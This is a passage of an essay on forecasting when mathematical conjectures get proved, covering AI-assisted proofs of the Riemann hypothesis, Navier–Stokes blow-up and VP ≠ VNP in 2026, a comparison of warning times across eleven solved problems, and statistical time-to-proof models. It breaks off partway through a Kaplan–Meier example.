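None of the long-running records foreshadowed the proof. The proven share of zeros on the critical line, the zero-free region and the bounds on exceptions had all improved over the decades, but the November proof did not grow out of the methods behind any of them. The theorems of Weil, Stepanov and Deligne were a better guide to what a proof might look like. But mathematicians had known this for half a century without finding a way to carry the arguments over to whole numbers, so the theorems did not help predict when a proof would come.

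The August record and the November proof both use Weil's formula connecting zeros and primes, and one of Alpöge's steps in October concerned the same positivity condition that lies behind the August matrix. But that formula has been a standard tool since the 1950s, and the new idea in August, the inequality for matrices, runs into a barrier that the November proof had to avoid. The main link between the two results is the solver, an advanced version of Claude, along with Alpöge himself. In August a non-mathematician supplied encouragement, while by November an expert had spent months guiding the model.

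The August result was a reason to expect more from AI systems in general, but it gave little reason to think this problem was close to being solved. The October result was a warning about the problem itself. It used known tools to move the limit on the zeros from 1 to 7/8, and its ideas contributed to the proof. By the definition used for the other cases, the warning time was 45 days, from 6 October to 20 November. Outsiders had less evidence, because Alpöge's steps were private. On 19 November, the newest article listed in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's series on mathematics and AI, was about what a race to find unusual elliptic curves revealed about AI's "current limits".

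In May 2026, a reasonable estimate of the chance of a proof within a year would have been well under 1%. Claude's record might have justified 2%, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis result perhaps 10%. A higher estimate in October would have been hard to defend, since nobody outside Anthropic had evidence that getting from 7/8 to ½ would take weeks instead of decades.

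## Navier–Stokes blow-up and VP versus VNP

On 20 November 2026, the day he released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge posted a proof, written with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about how many additions and multiplications a formula needs. Specialists in fluids had been getting closer to a proof for years, while the approaches tried on VP versus VNP had not come near one.

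### Can a smooth flow break down?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The term (u·∇)u appears because a moving fluid carries its own velocity along. On the right, p is the pressure, the viscosity ν evens out differences in velocity, and f is any outside force. A second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or can reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blow-up.

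Without an outside force, a fluid's total energy never increases, but this alone doesn't rule out infinite speeds, because the energy could concentrate in ever smaller regions. Suppose an eddy of size 1 and speed 1 could turn, in one unit of time, into a copy half as large and twice as fast. The copy has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so it needs only half the energy. It has half as far to go at twice the speed, so it can produce the next copy in a quarter of the time. The whole infinite sequence takes 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 units of time. Viscosity has the same relative strength at every stage, because that strength depends on size times speed, which doesn't change. In two dimensions the copy would need as much energy as the original, and mathematicians proved long ago that two-dimensional flows stay smooth.

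Partial results restricted what a singularity could look like. Caffarelli, Kohn and Nirenberg proved in 1982 that singular points cannot fill even a curve in space and time, though isolated ones remained possible. In 2003 Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák proved that the integral of |u|³ over all space must grow without limit before a blow-up. For the imaginary eddy this integral is the same at every stage, so the eddy cannot shrink to a blow-up without leaving some motion behind at each stage.

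Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, gave a reason to doubt that the usual methods could ever prove smoothness. He replaced the term (u·∇)u with an averaged version that obeys the same energy law and essentially all the same upper estimates, then constructed solutions that blow up. A proof of smoothness that used only the energy law and those estimates would also apply to the averaged equation, whose solutions can blow up. His result left open the possibility of proving blow-up for the original equation.

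### Two routes to a singularity

Guo Luo and Thomas Hou published simulations in 2014 that pointed to a singularity in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. In their simulated cylinder of fluid, the rate of spin at one place on the wall increased 300 million-fold. This was evidence, not proof, because a simulation cannot follow the spin to infinity. Jiajie Chen and Hou proved that the singularity forms in papers from 2022 and 2023. They computed a flow pattern that nearly keeps its shape as it shrinks, used a computer to bound the error, and proved that an exact solution stays close to it. But their singularity forms at the wall, and the Navier–Stokes question is about a fluid without walls.

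Many researchers expected a singularity away from walls to be unstable, so an ordinary simulation would drift away from it. In September 2025 Google DeepMind and academic colleagues, including Buckmaster, used neural networks to find families of unstable singularities in several simpler fluid equations. Some of their solutions were accurate enough to be starting points for computer-assisted proofs.

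The second route used the outside force, f. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and define f as whatever makes the equation balance, but keeping f smooth up to the singularity is difficult. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been working on this for several years. Tao (2026) explains that they add a small, rapidly varying ripple to a flow, which amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates. They repeat this with finer and finer ripples, which barely affect the coarser ones.

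On 7 September 2026 Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that, with substantial help from AI, they had used this approach to prove blow-up with a smooth force for three fluid equations, including Euler's in three dimensions. About 12 hours later OpenAI announced a singularity for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. According to The Next Web, an internal model had found it in 88 hours using about 10,000 agents at once, or about a century of agent time, and the work cost millions of dollars. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of its prize problem, a blow-up with a smooth force counts as a solution, so OpenAI's result settled the Millennium problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised its result in full.

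The result of 20 November is for the version without a force. If f = 0, the three-dimensional equations for an incompressible fluid have solutions that start smooth and blow up in finite time. The proof uses the first route, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes its two stages. Alpöge and Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, first built an approximate solution numerically. It is "discretely self-similar", meaning it repeats itself at a smaller size after each step, as the imaginary eddy does. They then proved that an exact solution lies near it.

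The second stage resembles a proof that 2 has a square root. The square of 1.4142 is slightly less than 2 and the square of 1.4143 is slightly more, so some number between them has a square of exactly 2. For fluids, the computer has to keep guaranteed upper and lower limits on every number it calculates. Buckmaster had described this method in a July talk, and theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted the abstract.

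The proof comes with a Lean formalisation. Tao called its general strategy "broadly clear" and one of the expected paths, but said the paper needed more work to become a properly written proof. The same day, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a more readable proof of the corresponding result for Euler's equations.

The warning time was about four years, counted from Chen and Hou's first paper, and observers had several signs along the way, unlike in most of the other cases. In late 2025 an informed observer might have given a one-in-three chance of a blow-up proof within ten years. By September 2026, specialists widely expected that a blow-up was possible even without a force, according to Tao's *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). An even chance of a proof within a year would have been reasonable then, and the proof came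 ten and a half weeks later.

### The permanent and the determinant

VP versus VNP is about two nearly identical formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For a larger square table, each formula adds up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row without using a column twice, but the determinant gives half of these products a minus sign.

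A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The determinant is still easy to compute, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another does not change it, and a few thousand arithmetic steps are enough to reduce the table to a simple form this way. The same subtraction can change the permanent, and the best known methods for computing it take roughly 2ⁿ steps for an n-by-n table.

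Leslie Valiant made this difference precise in 1979 using algebraic circuits, which build a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication and can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials whose circuit size, degree and number of variables all grow no faster than some fixed power of n. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The determinant is in VP and the permanent is in VNP. Valiant proved that if the permanent had small circuits then everything in VNP would, at least in ordinary arithmetic. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP therefore amounts to the claim that circuits for the permanent must grow faster than any power of n. It is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

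### Forty-seven years of weak bounds

One way to compare the two formulas is to write a permanent as a determinant. For a two-by-two table this takes one change of sign, since ad + bc is the determinant of the table with rows a, −b and c, d. A three-by-three permanent needs a seven-by-seven determinant. For an n-by-n permanent, a determinant of size 2ⁿ − 1 is always enough, and Mignon and Ressayre proved in 2004 that the size must be at least n²/2. For n = 100, these bounds are about 10³⁰ and 5,000.

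Bounds for general circuits were weaker still. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), the best methods dated from work by Strassen in 1973 and Baur and Strassen in 1983, and nobody had proved a lower bound for the permanent of higher order than n² log n. The table has n² entries, so this bound barely exceeds the number of steps needed to read them.

The largest advance came in 2021, when Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas proved that circuits with any fixed number of layers need more than polynomial size to compute certain formulas. Their result did not separate VP from VNP, because one of these formulas, for multiplying a chain of matrices, is itself in VP. Circuits in VP can also use more layers as n grows, and about (log n)² layers are always enough.

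Around 2001, Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began Geometric Complexity Theory, a published programme to separate the permanent from the determinant by comparing the symmetries of the two formulas. In 2016 Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova proved that the simplest version of the plan could not work.

### Two proofs in four hours

Anthropic released its proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another 3 hours and 47 minutes later. Claude is the only listed author of Anthropic's paper. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research model found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's formal proof has about 440,000 lines.

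Anthropic proved that circuits for the permanent need a size of at least about 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI proved a bound with the exponent (log n)^(5/4). The conjecture required only a bound that eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Anthropic's bound, which equals n to the power (log n)^(1/3), does so very slowly. Ignoring constant factors in the exponent and taking logarithms to base 2, it reaches n³ when n is about 134 million and n¹⁰ when n has about 300 digits. The best known circuits have a size of about 2ⁿ, so the smallest possible circuit size is still almost completely unknown.

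Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the two methods looked similar. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he wrote that both first do something like compressing or shortening the computation and both end with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization means building an object that differs from the first item on a list in one place, from the second in another, and so on, so that it cannot be on the list. Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to prove that no list contains all the real numbers.

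Aaronson thought the proofs avoided the "natural proofs" barrier by using diagonalization. This barrier applies to arguments that identify hard functions by an easily tested property that most functions have. If such an argument worked against general circuits, it would also break widely used kinds of cryptography. Diagonalization constructs one particular hard object and needs no such property.

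Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he co-writes, that Anthropic's proof splits into two cases using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s to study matrix multiplication. One case ends with diagonalization and the other with an argument about the rank of matrices. The proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, so the published programme contributed little or nothing to it directly.

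Fortnow called the theorem the year's most important result in computational complexity "for now". *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the result went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. Neither Fortnow nor Varun Kanade of Oxford thought the new methods were enough to settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers can manipulate bits in ways that algebraic circuits can't.

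By the definition used for the other cases, VP ≠ VNP had no warning time. Nobody had published a result that others recognised as opening the route that worked, and nothing in the records suggested it. In January 2026 a complexity theorist would have had little reason to put the chance of a proof within ten years above 5%.

### A common cause

Suppose VP versus VNP had a 2% chance of being solved in any given year, independently of everything else. The chance of a proof appearing within three days of the Navier–Stokes proof was then about 1 in 2,600. This exaggerates the coincidence, because people would also have noticed a solution to any other famous problem that week. With a hundred such problems, each with the same odds, the chance that at least one would be solved in those seven days is about 4%. The dates alone are therefore only moderate evidence of a common cause.

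The rest of 2026 is stronger evidence. Quanta Magazine lists ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August, hundreds of papers on 6 October and three more results on 26 October. In another result, from 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song gave an algorithm that finds the lowest-weight network connecting a set of points in time proportional to the size of the input. According to Aaronson, his wife had spent about two years on this problem. The paper credits its main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra.

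These problems had little in common before 2026. The tools for Navier–Stokes were computer-assisted analysis and a numerical search that had been improving for a decade. Progress on VP versus VNP had stalled, and a published programme for solving it played no part in the solution. In 2026, AI systems solved both. They could combine known techniques from different fields and try far more approaches than a group of specialists could.

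The companies also influenced when results were announced. OpenAI is unlikely to have found, written up and formalised its proof of VP ≠ VNP in under four hours, so it presumably had one almost ready when Anthropic published. In September, Tao wrote that outside events had forced Alpöge and Buckmaster to release their work much earlier than planned. Competition can therefore bunch announcements into a few days even when the discoveries are weeks apart, but it does not explain why so many old problems were solved in the same half-year.

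When progress on different problems has a common cause, an advance on one can be a warning about another. Alpöge wrote in November that, while working further on an earlier OpenAI result about the Ehrhart conjecture in geometry, he saw a difficult differential equation handled accurately and "immediately understood Navier-Stokes was going to fall". He was recalling this after the event, but his inference was sound.

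Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, had relied on the history of a single problem. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls thinking in January that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain puzzles, was 10 to 20 years away, but it took seven months. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) gives a similar example. Colouring the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour was known to need at least five colours, and the 2018 proof of this bound used a graph with 1,581 points. Gasarch assumed that OpenAI had raised the bound to six by searching for a larger graph, but the proof used an entirely different approach.

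## What the cases share and where they differ

Gasarch had made two forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture before the one in January 2026. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. Only the 2016 forecast was right, with a few months to spare. Comparing many solved problems might be a better guide than the history of one.

The start dates below are partly a matter of choice. The count starts in 1940 for prime gaps, with Erdős's first record; in 1967 for sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions, with the discovery of the Leech lattice; and in 2000 for Navier–Stokes, with the Clay Institute's prize list, though that question is older.

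| Problem | Years open | Record before the proof | Did the proof use it? | Reduction or programme behind the proof | Warning time | Who was surprised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | about 355 | Exponents up to 4 million | No | Ribet's reduction, 1986 | 8 years | Nearly all specialists |
| Poincaré conjecture | 99 | None in three dimensions | – | Hamilton's Ricci flow programme, 1982 | about 20 years | Most people outside the programme |
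| Kepler conjecture | 387 | Density at most 0.7731 (target 0.7405) | No | Fejes Tóth's reduction, 1953 | 45 years | Few specialists after 1996 |
| Sphere packing, 8 and 24 dimensions | 49 | Bound within 0.00001% of the target | Yes | Cohn and Elkies's method, 2003 | 13 years | Specialists, by the timing |
| Bounded prime gaps | 73 | Fraction of the average gap, 0 since 2005 | Yes | Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım's sieve, 2005 | 8 years | Nearly all specialists |
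| Cap sets | 34 | Slightly better than 3ⁿ/n | No | Croot, Lev and Pach's method, 2016 | 3 weeks | Most specialists |
| Sensitivity conjecture | 29 | About ½ log₂ n neighbours | No | Gotsman and Linial's reduction, 1992 | 27 years | Most specialists |
| Unit distances | 80 | Exponent between 1 and 4/3 | No | None that anyone recognised | None | Nearly everyone |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 | 67.2% of zeros on the line | No | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October 2026 | 45 days | Nearly everyone |
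| Navier–Stokes blow-up | 26 | Accuracy of simulated singularities | Yes | Chen and Hou's method, 2022 | 4 years | Few specialists by September 2026 |
| VP ≠ VNP | 47 | Lower bound of about n² log n | No | None that anyone recognised | None | Nearly everyone |

Ten of the eleven problems had a record of some kind, and in seven of those ten the proof made no use of it. The exponent checks for Fermat's Last Theorem, the density bounds for Kepler's conjecture and the share of zeros on the critical line all came from methods that could never have produced a proof. In the other three, the people who improved the record were working on the method that later produced the proof. How fast a record improves therefore matters less than whether the method behind it could lead to a proof, which specialists often know.

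Seven problems had four years or more of warning, four had 45 days or less, and none fell in between. How long a problem had been open made no visible difference. Kepler's conjecture, the oldest, had 45 years of warning, and the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, had 45 days.

Geometers had known Hamilton's programme for twenty years, and complexity theorists had known the cube question for 27, but few in either group expected the proof when it came. A reduction or programme replaces the original problem with another without showing how hard the new one is. Specialists were least surprised by Kepler's conjecture and the Navier–Stokes blow-up, where the plan was already in print and much of the remaining work was calculation.

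Four of the eleven problems were solved with almost no warning. AI systems, or mathematicians working with them, solved three of these in 2026. The fourth, cap sets, was the only one of the seven earlier problems with so little warning. If the year made no difference, at least three of the four would fall in 2026 by chance about 9% of the time. This suggests that the year mattered, but eleven hand-picked problems are not enough to settle the question.

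### "From zero to a hundred"

In April 2016 the complexity theorists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan came across a short paper that claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Missing Mate in Ten* (2016), they wrote that it was as if chess champions had played an opening for decades and all missed a forced mate in ten moves. They doubted the paper and asked whether experts could ever overlook so short a proof. Less than seven weeks later, Ellenberg and Gijswijt posted a few-page proof for cap sets.

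Lipton and Regan also thought that solutions to big problems rarely go "from zero to a hundred", because there are often partial results along the way. Their examples were Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved for many prime exponents before Wiles, and Zhang's theorem on prime gaps.

If any earlier theorem about a problem counts as a partial result, all eleven problems had some, and the opinion is true but uninformative. A stricter test is whether the proof built on a step that was published at least a year earlier and already connected to the problem. Seven of the eleven pass. Cap sets, unit distances, the Riemann hypothesis and VP versus VNP fail, which is too many for "rarely". The Fermat example also mixes two kinds of partial result. Wiles needed Ribet's theorem, which Lipton and Regan also mention, but not the long list of primes.

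Lipton and Regan applied their opinion to P versus NP. If P and NP differ, one might expect mathematicians to prove first that SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, takes more than linear time. They would then prove a higher bound, and finally one that grows faster than every power of the formula's length. Lipton and Regan noted that this was not happening and that even the first step seemed hopeless.

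VP versus VNP is the solved problem most closely related to that one. Nobody had proved a lower bound of n³ or n⁴ for the permanent before Anthropic and OpenAI proved lower bounds that eventually exceed every power of n.

The same thing happened a day later with matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n³ steps, and ω is the smallest exponent that can replace the 3. It can't be less than 2, because there are about n² entries to read. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that ω is at most about 2.81. OpenAI proved on 6 October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and on 24 November that it is exactly 9/4. The lower bound went from the obvious 2 to the true answer in one step. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Many of his colleagues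 had been extremely confident that ω was 2.

### Judging whether a problem is ready

Maynard told Nautilus that he thinks of the twin prime conjecture and the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) as a pair of remote islands. They resemble each other but are far from anything mathematicians know how to prove. "You need a much more developed idea to cross an ocean," he said. He thinks one such idea might solve both.

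The image suits a problem with a known barrier, such as parity for twin primes, better than one whose obstacle nobody can identify. In the same article, Jacob Tsimerman said that nobody had proposed a strategy for the Riemann hypothesis that was "even semi-plausible". His description of the known approaches was accurate, but the proof used a different one. Tsimerman also warned that mathematicians sometimes dismiss a problem too quickly, and it later emerged that he had set aside the idea that solved the unit distance problem.

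Sometimes reframing a problem matters more than finding better techniques. Curtis McMullen of Harvard thinks mathematicians were stuck on the Poincaré conjecture because they had put the question in the wrong framework, not because they lacked techniques. Thurston's broader conjecture then suggested which techniques to use. Sarnak (2004), in *Problems of the Millennium*, wrote that Frey, Serre and Ribet had similarly changed the outlook on Fermat's Last Theorem by connecting it to a mainstream conjecture, and he contrasted this with the position of the Riemann hypothesis.

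Gasarch was more sceptical about partial results. In *Computational Complexity*'s "Is MATH Ready for P=NP?" (2021), he asked whether anyone had made progress on P versus NP and answered, "I think not." Researchers had proved that certain techniques cannot work, but his students laugh when he tells them this is progress. Ryan Williams had ruled out some fast algorithms for SAT that use very little memory, and he and Sam Buss then proved that existing techniques could not improve the result. Researchers had also proved lower bounds for restricted kinds of circuit. Gasarch thought people would be much better able to debate the value of these results once somebody had solved the problem.

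After reading a draft of Gasarch's post, the computer scientist Harry Lewis suggested defining progress on a problem as published work that the eventual solution will cite. Turning lead into gold is possible, but alchemists were wrong to think they were getting closer to it. Jumping off higher and higher buildings was not progress towards an aeroplane. By Lewis's definition, Ribet was making progress on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986, but the teams that raised the exponent record to four million were not. The definition is hard to fault, but nobody can apply it until the problem is solved.

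Gasarch proposes a test that can be applied before a problem is solved. He calls mathematics "not ready" for a problem if there has been no progress and there is no plan. He thought mathematics had been ready for the Poincaré conjecture, but suggested that the closest analogy to P versus NP might be the three construction problems of ancient Greece, one of which was to divide any angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass. Mathematicians took more than 2,200 years to show that all three were impossible, and needed a new way of looking at numbers to do it. By Gasarch's test, mathematics was probably not ready for VP versus VNP at the start of 2026, since the one prominent programme for solving it had not come close.

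Fortnow still considers P versus NP out of reach. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), posted ten days after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, he predicts that he will not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof must show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he thinks researchers have no real understanding of what computation can do. He compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. One reader replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, so Fortnow would have to be just as sure that people could not solve the problem in centuries. The reader added that proving the Kepler conjecture had also required ruling out every possible denser arrangement of spheres.

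The reader's objection is a good reason not to be certain, but it doesn't help predict when the problem will be solved. Some of Fortnow's reasons are also the same ones people gave for VP versus VNP. A better reason for caution is that the new methods do not seem to carry over from algebraic circuits to ordinary computers.

Confidence that a conjecture is true does not indicate how soon someone will prove it. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) reports three polls in which Gasarch asked researchers about P versus NP. The share who believed that P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, but Gasarch saw no progress towards a proof in that time.

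### Hilbert's forecast

In a lecture around 1920, David Hilbert predicted when three simple-sounding but extremely hard problems would be solved. He said there had been much progress on the Riemann hypothesis and hoped to live to see a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem seemed to need entirely new methods, so perhaps the youngest people in the room would see it solved. He said nobody in the hall would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Cosgrave, in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*, takes the story from Constance Reid's biography of Hilbert, which relies on the memories of Carl Ludwig Siegel, then a student at Göttingen.

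The problems were solved in the reverse order. In 1929 Aleksandr Gelfond proved that e^π and the related number 2^√−2 are transcendental. Siegel soon extended the method to 2^√2 but refused to publish because he thought Gelfond would prove it himself. Rodion Kuzmin published a proof in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive. Fermat's Last Theorem was proved in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

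Hilbert was using partial progress as a sign of closeness. The recent advances on the Riemann hypothesis probably included Hardy's theorem of 1914 about zeros on the critical line. Nobody had a comparable record for 2^√2, but a useful idea was already in print. In 1916 George Pólya had proved that if a function is smooth everywhere in the complex plane, takes whole-number values at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and grows more slowly than 2ᶻ by a definite margin, it must be a polynomial. Gelfond's argument for e^π is similar:

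1. Suppose that e^π is not transcendental. At any Gaussian integer a + bi, the function e^(πz) equals (e^π)ᵃ × (−1)ᵇ, so none of these values is transcendental either.
2. Write the function as a series that matches it at one Gaussian integer after another. Because the function grows slowly enough, the nth coefficient is at most about e^(−n ln n).
3. Numbers built from the values in step 1 cannot be arbitrarily close to 0 without being 0. Here, a coefficient that is not 0 must be at least about e^(−½ n ln n), which is larger than the limit in step 2.
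4. So the coefficients are all 0 from some point on, and the function is a polynomial. But e^(πz) is not a polynomial, which is a contradiction.

One forecast shows little about how well mathematicians can predict which problems will be solved first. Three problems can be solved in six orders, so a random guess would be exactly backwards one time in six. People also retell Hilbert's forecast because it got the order exactly backwards, and nobody has collected the correct predictions other professors made in their lectures.

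### Open problems with rising records

All eleven problems in the table have been solved, so the table cannot show how often problems with similar records remain unsolved. Several famous problems have had rising records for decades and are still open.

The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture predicts, from the number of solutions an elliptic curve has modulo each prime, whether the curve has finitely or infinitely many solutions in fractions, and how many independent ones there are. Manjul Bhargava of Princeton said in Scientific American's *The Top Unsolved Questions in Mathematics Remain Mostly Mysterious* (2021) that he and his colleagues had proved it for more than 66% of elliptic curves. The comparable figure for the Riemann hypothesis was 67.2% three months before the proof, but a Yam News review of the seven Millennium problems in November 2026 still listed Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer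 as open, with partial results from OpenAI. In 2021 Ken Ono of the University of Virginia compared both problems to climbing Everest, and said he was sure mathematicians had reached Nepal but not sure they had reached base camp.

The Collatz conjecture also gained a partial result in September 2026, a theorem that ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics, credits to Lech Mazur. It states that a fixed positive share of all starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln n steps. For 13 the limit is 26 steps, and 13 takes nine. For 27 the limit is 34, but 27 takes 111, so it is outside the share the theorem covers. Earlier results had shown only that most numbers fall far below where they start, or that at least a vanishing share reach 1. The full conjecture remains open. Jeff Lagarias, an expert on the problem, answered "Yes and Never" when Gasarch asked him whether it was true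 and when someone would resolve it.

The bound on prime gaps also fell in 2026, but Weijie Su told 韩 in September that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still very far away. Some questions may have no proof within reach. Computers have found that the digits 0 to 9 appear about equally often in π, as mathematicians expect, but nobody knows how to prove that this continues for ever. McMullen said it would be easy to write down hundreds of problems that will almost certainly stay open for the next thousand years.

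These open problems matter for a common piece of reasoning. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems at the start of a decade, and mathematicians solve 50 of them by the end. Historians look back and find that 45 of the 50, or 90%, had partial progress beforehand. It is tempting to conclude that a problem with partial progress is likely to fall soon, but the answer depends on the 950 that nobody solved:

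| | If partial progress is common | If partial progress is rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsolved problems with partial progress | 855 of 950 | 255 of 950 |
| All problems with partial progress | 900 | 300 |
| Share of these solved in the decade | 45 of 900 = 5% | 45 of 300 = 15% |
| Share of the other problems solved | 5 of 100 = 5% | 5 of 700 = 0.7% |

In the first case, partial progress does not help predict a solution. In the second, it makes a solution about 20 times as likely, but the chance is still only 15%.

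For famous problems the first case is probably closer to the truth, because nearly all of them have been worked on enough to produce some partial result. A more specific signal, such as a published programme with a known missing step, should be rarer and therefore more useful. But nobody has counted how many programmes fail. Even among the eleven solved problems, at least five published routes did not lead to the proof: Miyaoka's and Vojta's for Fermat's Last Theorem, Poénaru's and Anderson's for the Poincaré conjecture, and Geometric Complexity Theory for VP versus VNP.

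### Selection by fame

Choosing famous problems also biases the sample, because some of the eleven are famous partly for how they were solved. The proofs for cap sets and sensitivity became well known because they were so short and unexpected, while a conjecture that is proved as expected after a series of small improvements attracts less attention. The share of abrupt solutions in the table is therefore probably higher than it would be in a random sample.

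A similar worry applies to AI's successes in 2026. If a company tries a model on hundreds of problems and announces only those it solves, the announced problems will tend to be ones that suit the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who had considered this objection reasonable until November. Yudkowsky argued that the objection failed once the Riemann hypothesis was proved, because for three decades people had named that problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. He added that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it around 2035.

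One way to avoid choosing problems because they were solved is to use a list drawn up beforehand. The Clay Institute chose its seven prize problems in 2000. In 2021, when only the Poincaré conjecture had been proved, Bhargava said this was one more than he would have expected. By the end of November 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved three of the seven, with warning times of about twenty years, four years and 45 days. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer and part of the Yang–Mills problem were still open.

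## Statistical models of how long conjectures stay open

The Clay Institute's list has only seven problems, but several people have used longer lists, mostly from Wikipedia, to estimate how long a conjecture usually stays open and how likely someone is to solve it by a given date. Their models use only the dates and no information about the mathematics.

### A constant chance each year

A conjecture's hazard rate is the chance per year that someone solves it, given that it is still open. The simplest model, the exponential model also used for radioactive decay, keeps this rate constant. If the rate is 1% and people pose 1,000 conjectures in the same year, mathematicians solve about 10 in the first year and 10 in the second, and about 370 are still open after a century. The share still open after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate.

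In this model, a problem's age does not affect its chance of being solved in the coming year. A conjecture that has been open for 300 years has the same 1% chance as one posed last week. The older conjecture is not "due" for a solution, and its long survival is not evidence that it is unusually hard.

The half-life, the time by which half of the conjectures are solved, is 0.693/λ. If λ is 1% a year, the half-life is 69 years and the average wait, 1/λ, is 100 years. The average is longer because a few conjectures stay open for centuries.

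### Estimates from lists of conjectures

In New Scientist in December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. According to *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), they used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate what share of such problems are solved within a given number of years.

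Readers objected that a sample of solved problems leaves out the ones that take longest. Suppose people had posed 1,000 conjectures in 1920, and each had a 1% chance of being solved in any year it was still open. Mathematicians would have solved about 630 by 2020, after an average of 42 years, whereas the average for all 1,000 would be 100 years.

Hisano and Sornette included open conjectures as well as solved ones. They found usable dates for 144 of the roughly 160 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, and of these 60 were solved and 84 were open in January 2012. Their main difficulty was that most conjectures are recent. The number of new ones had grown by about 2% a year, so only about 14% of all conjectures would be more than a century old. The data therefore contain few long waits, even if many conjectures do take that long to solve.

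To allow for this, Hisano and Sornette simulated lists of conjectures that grew by 2% a year, drawing each conjecture's waiting time at random from one of four kinds of distribution. They compared the results with the real list, leaving out waits of less than 20 years because Wikipedia probably omits many conjectures that were solved quickly. An exponential distribution with a rate of 0.01 a year fitted well, but the other three fitted about as well, and half a dozen solved conjectures did not match the model. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the data were too sparse and the conditions too changeable for a meaningful answer.

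They still offered a best guess of 41% for a solution to P versus NP by 2024. They do not show the calculation, though they say it allows for growth in the number of mathematicians. A constant rate of 0.01 per year gives the same figure for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely, to 2024. But by 2012 the problem, which is still open, had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. In a model where age doesn't matter, only the remaining 12 count, and the chance is about 11%.

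*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's analysis for the research group AI Impacts, uses a list of conjectures that the group took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. It applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which includes open problems for as long as they have been open. For example, if mathematicians solved three conjectures after 10, 40 and 60 years and two others are still open at ages 20 and 100, the estimator counts those two as unsolved for 20 and 100 years.

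1. At 10 years, one of five is solved, so the estimated share still open is 4/5, or 80%.
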